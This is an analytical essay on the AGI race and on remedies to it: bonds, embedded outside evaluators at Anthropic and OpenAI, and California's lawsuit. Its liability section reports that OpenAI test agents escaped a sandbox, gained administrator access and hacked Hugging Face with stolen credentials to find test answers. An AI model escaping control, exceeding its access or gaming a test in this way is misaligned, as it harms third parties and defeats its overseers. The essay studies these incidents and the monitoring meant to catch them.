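Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider races with any number of firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety as it tries to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first but makes the resulting AGI more likely to be catastrophic.

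When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. A simple illustration, which is not from the paper, suggests that this is because extra speed improves a firm's chances more when it has more rivals. Suppose all firms start level and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. If one of two firms spends 10% more on speed, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. If one of ten firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%.

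When the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the chance that it is catastrophic falls when the number of firms is below this threshold and rises when it is above. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a race between a few large companies.

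According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, in the working paper's model, if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Anthropic, by contrast, expects its competitors to carry on. Both reactions are plausible. A firm under less pressure from competitors can invest more in safety, but one that thinks a small lead will decide the outcome may see a rival's caution as a chance to get ahead. The model has not been tested on real companies, though Anthropic's pledge could have provided some evidence if it had ever led to a pause.

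The pledge may also have influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that safety frameworks of this kind became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Parts of a voluntary promise can therefore remain in law after the promise is withdrawn, if legislators have copied them. However, the SB 53 requirements described earlier did not include a duty to pause.

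### How large a bond would have to be

A company could make its promise more credible by giving a third party a bond, a sum of money that it loses if it breaks its word. In the 2026 race, the bond has to exceed the first-move gain. The following amounts are arithmetic on the published game, for a race of nine rounds with a prize of 100:

| Risk cap | Smallest bond if every breach is caught | Smallest bond if half are caught |
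|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 100 |
| 60% | 44 | 88 |
| 90% | 40 | 81 |

Even with perfect detection, each company must post a bond worth between 40% and 50% of the prize. At the 10% cap, a company that will lose its bond anyway may as well play Unsafe several times, but this adds less than half a unit to its gain. A bond of 51 would cover the extra gain too.

The terms of the bond matter as well as its size. Suppose both companies at the 60% cap post a bond of 45 units each and lose it for any Unsafe move. If one company breaks the agreement, the other gains about 47 units by copying it once. That is more than the bond it would lose, so the agreement can still collapse into retaliation. A much larger bond would prevent this, but would leave the company that kept the agreement with only 8.6 units. It makes more sense to penalise only the company that plays Unsafe first and let the other match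 it move for move.

The next table compares three promises at the 60% cap when a rival plays Unsafe once. Both companies would have earned 59 by staying Safe.

| Promise | The company's payoff | The rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional: the company stays Safe whatever happens | 8.6 | 103 |
| Conditional: the company copies the rival once | 56 | 56 |
| Conditional and bonded: the same, but the rival loses 45 for going first | 56 | 11 |

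The unconditional promise gives the rival a strong incentive to cheat, which is the danger Anthropic describes. The conditional promise removes most of that incentive if the company notices the rival's move and has time to respond. The bond deters cheating even without a response, because a rival whose move nobody copied would end up with 58, slightly less than if it had stayed Safe. But someone must decide who moved first, and companies that develop models in secret could argue about that for months.

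If winning a race were worth $100 billion and real companies faced the same incentives as these players, each would need to post a bond of $40 to $50 billion. At 5% interest, tying up $45 billion would cost more than $2 billion a year even if nobody cheated. In most real markets, a small lead probably wouldn't decide the whole prize, so a smaller bond would be enough. A smaller company might still be unable to afford it, and would then have to stay outside the agreement.

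### How well developers have kept earlier promises

Without a bond, rivals have to judge a promise partly by the company's record. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour in relation to eight commitments that AI companies began making to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

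A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, for example by protecting its weights well without publishing anything about it. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But a rival deciding whether to hold back cannot distinguish a promise kept in private from one that was ignored. The commitments were also much easier to keep than a pledge to pause. None of them required a company to stop training while its competitors continued, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence of whether a company would give up its lead.

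## Monitoring: outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Rivals would not have to guess whether a company had kept its promises if someone they trusted could look inside it. They can learn little from outside. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

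Until then, outside evaluations had mostly been tests of the models. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models, before release, since GPT-4. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they reveal little about whether the company skipped safety work while training the model.

### From pledge to contract

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators the first step in his plan for pacing AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, a team with ongoing access would verify that a company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according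 to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic first named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its embedded evaluator, but the two had yet to settle what Faculty could see and how it would report. Publication was the hardest question. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

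The fear of leaks has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the September pledge with METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

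| | Pledge | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, records and researchers |
| Subject | Safety practices, incidents, models and training | Risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
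| Publication | Key findings, without editorial control | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can also dispute a redaction in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But METR is the only evaluator with these rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

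OpenAI's agreements are narrower, and each assessor has its own task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI gives its models after their main training. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

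Amodei also wanted the evaluators to be permanent, while Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects longer engagements later. It promises "deep access", including to source code, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for the work, in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The agreements may well grow, as OpenAI says, but until they do, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to cut corners would know roughly what the assessors were checking.

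METR's six-person team at Anthropic may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team that size will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed.

Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic lists economic and operational independence among its conditions for evaluators of frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR, which relies on donations, reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Faculty's independence is more doubtful because its parent company, Accenture, has a stake in Claude's success. Accenture and Anthropic agreed to invest together in a centre that designs products around Claude. Goodfire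 reportedly turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence, but its work for OpenAI's researchers is still more like consulting than auditing.

Under Amodei's pledge, evaluators will verify, report and assess, and OpenAI's assessors will likewise investigate and publish, but neither group's tasks include halting a training run. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. An evaluator can show developers that something is wrong but has to rely on them, or on someone with power over them, to act.

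### How much an evaluator has to catch

A company that expects to gain G from an unsafe move will refrain only if the expected penalty is larger. If q is the chance of detection and F the penalty, the condition is

qF > G.

The first-move gain in the 2026 race experiment is about 50 units at the 10% risk cap. If an evaluator catches one Unsafe move in four, the penalty has to exceed about 200 units to deter the move, which is twice the prize for winning the race. A company that made the move and won would have earned only about 110 units, which would not cover the penalty.

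The next table shows how often an evaluator would have to catch a single Unsafe move to deter it. The figures are calculated from the published game, for a nine-round race in which the rival learns of the move only through the evaluator.

| What the company loses if caught | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Everything it earned in the race | 46% | 43% | 41% |
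| Its lead, because the rival copies the move once | Even 100% is not enough | 94% | 89% |

Monitoring that leads only to retaliation therefore has to be almost perfect. With a separate penalty, an evaluator who misses most violations can still deter them. But a heavy penalty also hurts honest companies if evaluators sometimes accuse them wrongly. If they do so at a rate f, the condition becomes (q − f)F > G. If q is 25% and f is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 250 units, and a company that never played Unsafe would expect to lose 12.5 of its 59 units.

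The terms of an agreement affect q in several ways. Suppose, purely for illustration, that evaluators can see two thirds of the relevant work, notice three quarters of the shortcuts in it, and can publish half of those in a form that leads to a penalty. Multiplying these fractions gives a q of one in four. Full freedom to publish would raise q to one in two and lower the necessary penalty from 200 to 100. Redaction rights can therefore matter as much as hiring many more evaluators.

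Outside evaluators have found weaknesses that developers missed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in three weeks they discovered several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. But both companies had invited someone to look for these flaws. A deliberate shortcut that a company hides is harder to find, and nobody has published an estimate of how often embedded evaluators would find one.

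An investigation in August illustrates how much outside evaluators depend on the access they are given. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

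### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators can also learn of a shortcut from an employee. If they have a one-in-four chance of finding a violation themselves, and an independent one-in-three chance of hearing about it from an employee, the chance of detection rises to one in two. So it matters whether employees think they can talk to evaluators safely.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the most detailed account, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says that investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood,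 who was helping METR with its investigation under contract. METR has since hired him. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press.

OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals in a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

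The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

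Wang's case seems different. She says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. Korbak and Balesni say the company also cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI responded that it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that this was not the only reason.

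The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own account. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, employees who don't know them may decide that speaking to an evaluator is too risky. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to do so. His report is second-hand, but it is what one would expect when nobody knows what is allowed.

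Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. But under Apollo's terms, it can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. At Anthropic, employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on risk, apart from the excluded categories. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would protect a nervous employee better than a conversation with a manager present, which could happen because the companies have discussed having their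 own staff watch evaluators at work.

### What a bad finding costs

If a violation has a one-in-four chance of being detected, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of $250,000, which is trivial for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations. (Lawsuits, covered in the next section, might involve much larger sums.) For now, an evaluator's finding hurts a developer mainly through publicity.

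Bad publicity can do AI developers serious harm. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack contributed to what The Wall Street Journal calls the first great national panic over AI safety. But the attack had been public since July, before METR's report appeared, and an attack on another company attracts more press coverage than skipped tests. The alarm also spread to the whole industry, and a scandal that damages every developer does little to deter one of them from cutting safety work to get ahead of the others.

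Evaluators also have reasons to soften what they publish. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions in drafting and redacting the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

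A developer that lets in outside evaluators also risks bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids. If customers and regulators do not think less of a company for refusing evaluators, voluntary monitoring can leave the more open company worse off.

### Clearing a company of suspicion

Monitoring can also prevent retaliation by showing that a suspected shortcut did not happen. On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Researchers read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so a rival could easily have taken this as a sign that OpenAI had given up some safety for speed. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and warned about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

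Rivals have little reason to take a competitor's word on such a matter. An evaluator's word is worth more, but how much more depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a real shortcut. Suppose company B thinks there is a 40% chance that company A has cut a corner, and an evaluator who never makes false accusations then reports finding nothing:

| Chance that the evaluator would have caught it | B's suspicion afterwards |
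|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 95% | 3% |

An evaluator who catches one violation in four could deter cheating if the penalty were large enough, but would barely reassure a worried rival. To do that, the evaluator would need much better access. The report would also have to arrive before the rival reacts, so Apollo's four-month assignment is unlikely to settle a rumour that spreads in a day.

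Anthropic's terms also exclude model architecture, which would prevent METR from settling a dispute like the one over Astra if it concerned an Anthropic model. Anthropic excludes architecture because of the high risk of leaks. A possible compromise is to let an evaluator answer one agreed question, such as whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, and publish only yes or no.

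An evaluator who works with several developers can compare them directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies then approved what METR could disclose. One proposal for preventing leaks would make such comparisons harder by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR could still send separate teams, but they might not be able to share what they knew with each other.

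Rivals can also test each other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The tests covered tendencies such as flattering users, resisting shutdown and helping people misuse the model. A company that runs the tests itself doesn't need to trust an intermediary. But tests of public models cannot rule out a shortcut in an unreleased one, and companies are even less likely to open their internal models to a competitor than to a nonprofit. The two companies later came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

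### From voluntary to required checks

At the end of September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements, so it may have had some effect. But the signatories did not specify how the reviews should work, so a company can satisfy the accord with a superficial audit. The accord is also voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and a company that skips the audit faces no fixed penalty.

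State law could go further by requiring developers to accept audits, which would remove the disadvantage of being the only company that lets inspectors in. Illinois will impose such a duty from 2028, which is late given Amodei's warning in September 2026 that misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. California's approach involves a registry of auditors, which could help to keep out unqualified ones but does not by itself oblige anyone to hire an auditor. If developers still choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to please them.

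Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The regulator sends those examiners, so a bank cannot replace them with more agreeable ones. Anthropic, however, chose METR itself, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said such audits remain voluntary and "company-controlled" until developers make firm commitments and publish them.

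Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears instead that a few powerful American companies would write the standards for everyone else. An audit based on those standards could burden smaller competitors more than the companies that wrote them. Legislators who want an alternative could start with the minimum conditions that evaluators published in September, in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

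## Liability: California's lawsuit against OpenAI

An evaluator's finding has little consequence for a developer unless someone can hold the developer liable. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sought to do so by suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it tests its most advanced models, and in particular over the July attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

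### The attack and the allegations

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws in a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw and moved through the company's research network to a computer with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into it, partly with stolen credentials.

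Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that looked related to such tests. The direct damage therefore seems small compared with what the same agents might have done to a hospital or a bank.

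In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he can prove these claims, the attack will be a documented case of a developer cutting safety work to move faster.

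Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks. California says OpenAI had made only 27 of them public when the suit began. In one alleged incident, agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. In another, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

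OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

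### What California could win

The suit relies on two general laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other organisations' systems. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This argument suits a case where the measurable damage is small but the danger may be large.

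California asks for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack this way, they would total $88 million.

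The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement). This could be a much larger sum, but someone would have to work out how much OpenAI earned by testing unreleased models carelessly. Disgorgement is also a weak deterrent by itself. If only half of violations come to light, a company that gives up what it gained each time it is caught still keeps half of its gains on average.

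An injunction could have more effect than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order forbids the unsafe choice rather than putting a price on it, and a company that disobeys risks further penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

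### How large a charge has to be

The 2026 race experiment suggests roughly how large a charge must be to change a company's choice. The charges below are calculated from the published game, assuming nine rounds, a prize of 100 and a court that catches every Unsafe move.

| Smallest charge per Unsafe move | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To deter a single Unsafe move that a Safe rival never answers | 50 | 44 | 40 |
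| To make always Safe better than always Unsafe, if the rival is always Unsafe | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| To make always Safe better than any number of Unsafe moves, if the rival is always Unsafe | 6.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The charges in the first row are much larger because one Unsafe move against a Safe rival wins the whole prize. Against a rival that always races, a company has to play Unsafe nine times just to tie. With a charge of 7 per move, a company would therefore stop chasing such a rival, but the charge would do almost nothing to stop a company from starting the race. A court or legislature that wants to break the cycle at its beginning has to set the charge high enough to deter the first Unsafe move.

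For a race worth $1 billion, that means $400 million to $500 million. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, California would have to prove 80,000 to 100,000 violations to reach that amount.

The last row of the table differs from the second only at the 90% cap. There, a company facing a constant racer does best to play Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds, because the game exempts losers from setbacks. Liability would apply to losers too. If losers faced the same 90% cap, the company would earn an expected 3.3 units from eight Unsafe moves, less than the 5.4 it would get by staying Safe. It would still do slightly better with two or three Unsafe moves than with none.

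Liability that falls on only one company can backfire. Suppose company A loses 50 units for each Unsafe move and its rival loses nothing. At the 60% cap, A would gain about 47 units by copying a rival's Unsafe move, less than the 50 it would lose, so it would not copy the move. A would finish with 8.6 units and the rival with 103. A rival that knew this would have good reason to race. OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out therefore deserves attention, even if the allegations are true.

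The pressure on OpenAI may spread to other developers. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation. If a court rules against OpenAI, other developers would also have reason to think that a court might apply the same reasoning to them, though the ruling would have less effect on companies beyond the reach of American courts.

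### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

It might seem that a developer needs no lawsuit to make it fear a catastrophe, since the catastrophe would harm the developer too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes this. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whether or not it was the one that deployed. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

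Leader: πV − (1−π)D − I

Follower: −(1−π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose, to put numbers on this, that the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 60% chance of being safe and a catastrophe costs each player 200. The leader expects to lose 30. The follower expects to lose 80. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. With these figures, the prize that justifies deployment depends on who is deciding and why:

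| Reason to deploy | The prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 17 |
| The leader expects a gain | 150 |
| The two players together expect a gain | 283 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe raises the second and third thresholds but not the first, so the region grows.

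Private liability changes the comparison because only the leader pays it. If the leader owes an extra amount L after an unsafe deployment, it prefers to lead only when the prize exceeds

(I + (1−π)L)/π.

This equals the threshold for the two players together, (I + 2(1−π)D)/π, when L = 2D. Tan calls setting L = 2D the double liability rule, because it makes the leader count the rival's losses as well as its own. In the example, L would be 400. Tan writes that this amount eliminates the suicide region, but by the definition above a liability of D, or 200, is enough to do that, and the other 200 protects the rival.

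Tan acknowledges that neither amount is realistic if D is the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums still help and that the developer should put up the money before it deploys. The developer would forfeit the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan's formula doesn't reflect this, because under it the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the leader is certain to forfeit the money for deploying without a certificate, the necessary sum falls from 2D to 2(1−π)D, which is 160 in the example. Such a rule could also work when a catastrophe would leave nobody to collect payment, but it requires certifiers who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

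The model's most pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If the rival might also wait, following is less dangerous than the second formula implies. In the example, a player that expects to lose 30 by deploying should do so only if it thinks the rival is more than 37.5% likely to deploy. A liability of 50, far below Tan's threshold, would raise that figure to 62.5%. Partial liability may therefore be enough when companies are unsure whether their rivals will deploy, but it would achieve little when everyone expects a rival to race.

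A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival is harder to deter. If it thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, it sees deploying first as avoiding an expected loss of 20, as well as winning the prize. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Offsetting it would take another 50 units of liability, and deterring the companies most worried about catastrophe would take the largest liability.

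Sharing the prize would also work. By Tan's formula, the follower in the example would need 47% of it with no liability, or about 24% with a liability of 200.

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, will not slow the race unless it leads to new liability or a shared prize. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and says it has since isolated its tests better and increased monitoring. If that account is even partly true, the attack changed the company's behaviour somewhat. But a company can improve its sandboxes and still race at the same speed, and Bonta's suit is an attempt to impose the kind of liability that Tan thinks could slow the race.

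### When penalties slow useful work

A penalty large enough to stop a dangerous race can also stop a fairly harmless one. In the race model of *To regulate or not*, with the payoffs used earlier for voluntary agreements, both companies gain from racing when the risk is below 33%. At a risk of 10%, two unsafe companies each earn about 69 per round on average, while two safe ones each earn 51, so a penalty that forced both to be safe would reduce each company's earnings by about 18 per round.

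Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) compared penalties with rewards in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*. They found that penalties slow down unsafe companies under some conditions, but reduce innovation through over-regulation under others. Rewarding companies that follow safety measures avoided this loss of innovation in several scenarios, because it let them be both safe and fast.

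In the model, if a reward raises a safe company's speed from 1 to 1.6, the company overtakes an unsafe rival moving at 1.5, so cutting safety no longer wins the race. Two safe companies then earn 81 each per round, more than the 69 they would get by racing at low risk. A regulator who did not know the true risk could offer this reward without worrying that it would suppress useful work.

A government could provide the extra speed by giving safe developers computing power or quicker approvals, but it would have to do so in every race, whereas a penalty that deters unsafe behaviour rarely has to be collected. In the 2026 experiment, a cash reward large enough to offset the first-move gain at the 60% cap would cost 88 units for two companies, nearly as much as the prize. Making safe companies faster also has a drawback if knowledge of how to control AI advances at its own slower rate, as Fudenberg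 and Koh assume.

Evidence from American manufacturing suggests that moderate liability need not suppress innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, perhaps because firms redesigned their products to make them safer. Only very high costs were associated with less innovation. The finding may not carry over to frontier AI, because the manufacturers were not racing for a single prize and the harm their products could do was limited.

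### Companies that cannot pay

Even a very large company can be judgment-proof. If skipping a safety test creates a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $50 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can pay only a tenth of the damage, so its expected bill is $5 billion, and it will skip the test if doing so is worth $10 billion to it. A start-up worth $1 billion would face an expected bill of only $10 million.

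Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that may have to pay out has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to carry insurance or similar cover, which made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. The rule substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms, and much of the improvement came from production moving to larger firms. AI development could shift to larger firms in the same way. If the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is right, having fewer developers might make the race less intense, but it would also concentrate control of a powerful technology.

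Insurers have long records of oil spills but none of AI catastrophes, and no insurer could cover a $5 trillion loss. The American nuclear industry deals with a similar problem by making all reactor operators contribute to the cost of a serious accident at any other operator's reactor. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But if five developers shared every loss equally, each would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused, which would weaken its incentive to be careful unless careless developers paid more.

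### Harm that is hard to prove, and courts that are slow

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in detail, but many victims will never learn that an AI agent harmed them. If California's figures are right, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents that OpenAI had recorded. Liability can make this secrecy worse, because OpenAI's own count of its failures is now one of the most damaging parts of the case against it, and another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to record incidents. A court or legislature could make recording and disclosure more attractive by lowering penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and raising them sharply for those it conceals.

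Negligence is also hard to prove, because a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If every developer has trouble controlling its agents, as OpenAI says, each can claim to be no worse than the others. A race that lowers everyone's safety standards could then lower the legal standard too. American courts can reject this defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution. Strict liability avoids the problem, because the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The court also doesn't have to judge technical safety work that it may not understand. A California law, AB 316, already rules out another defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

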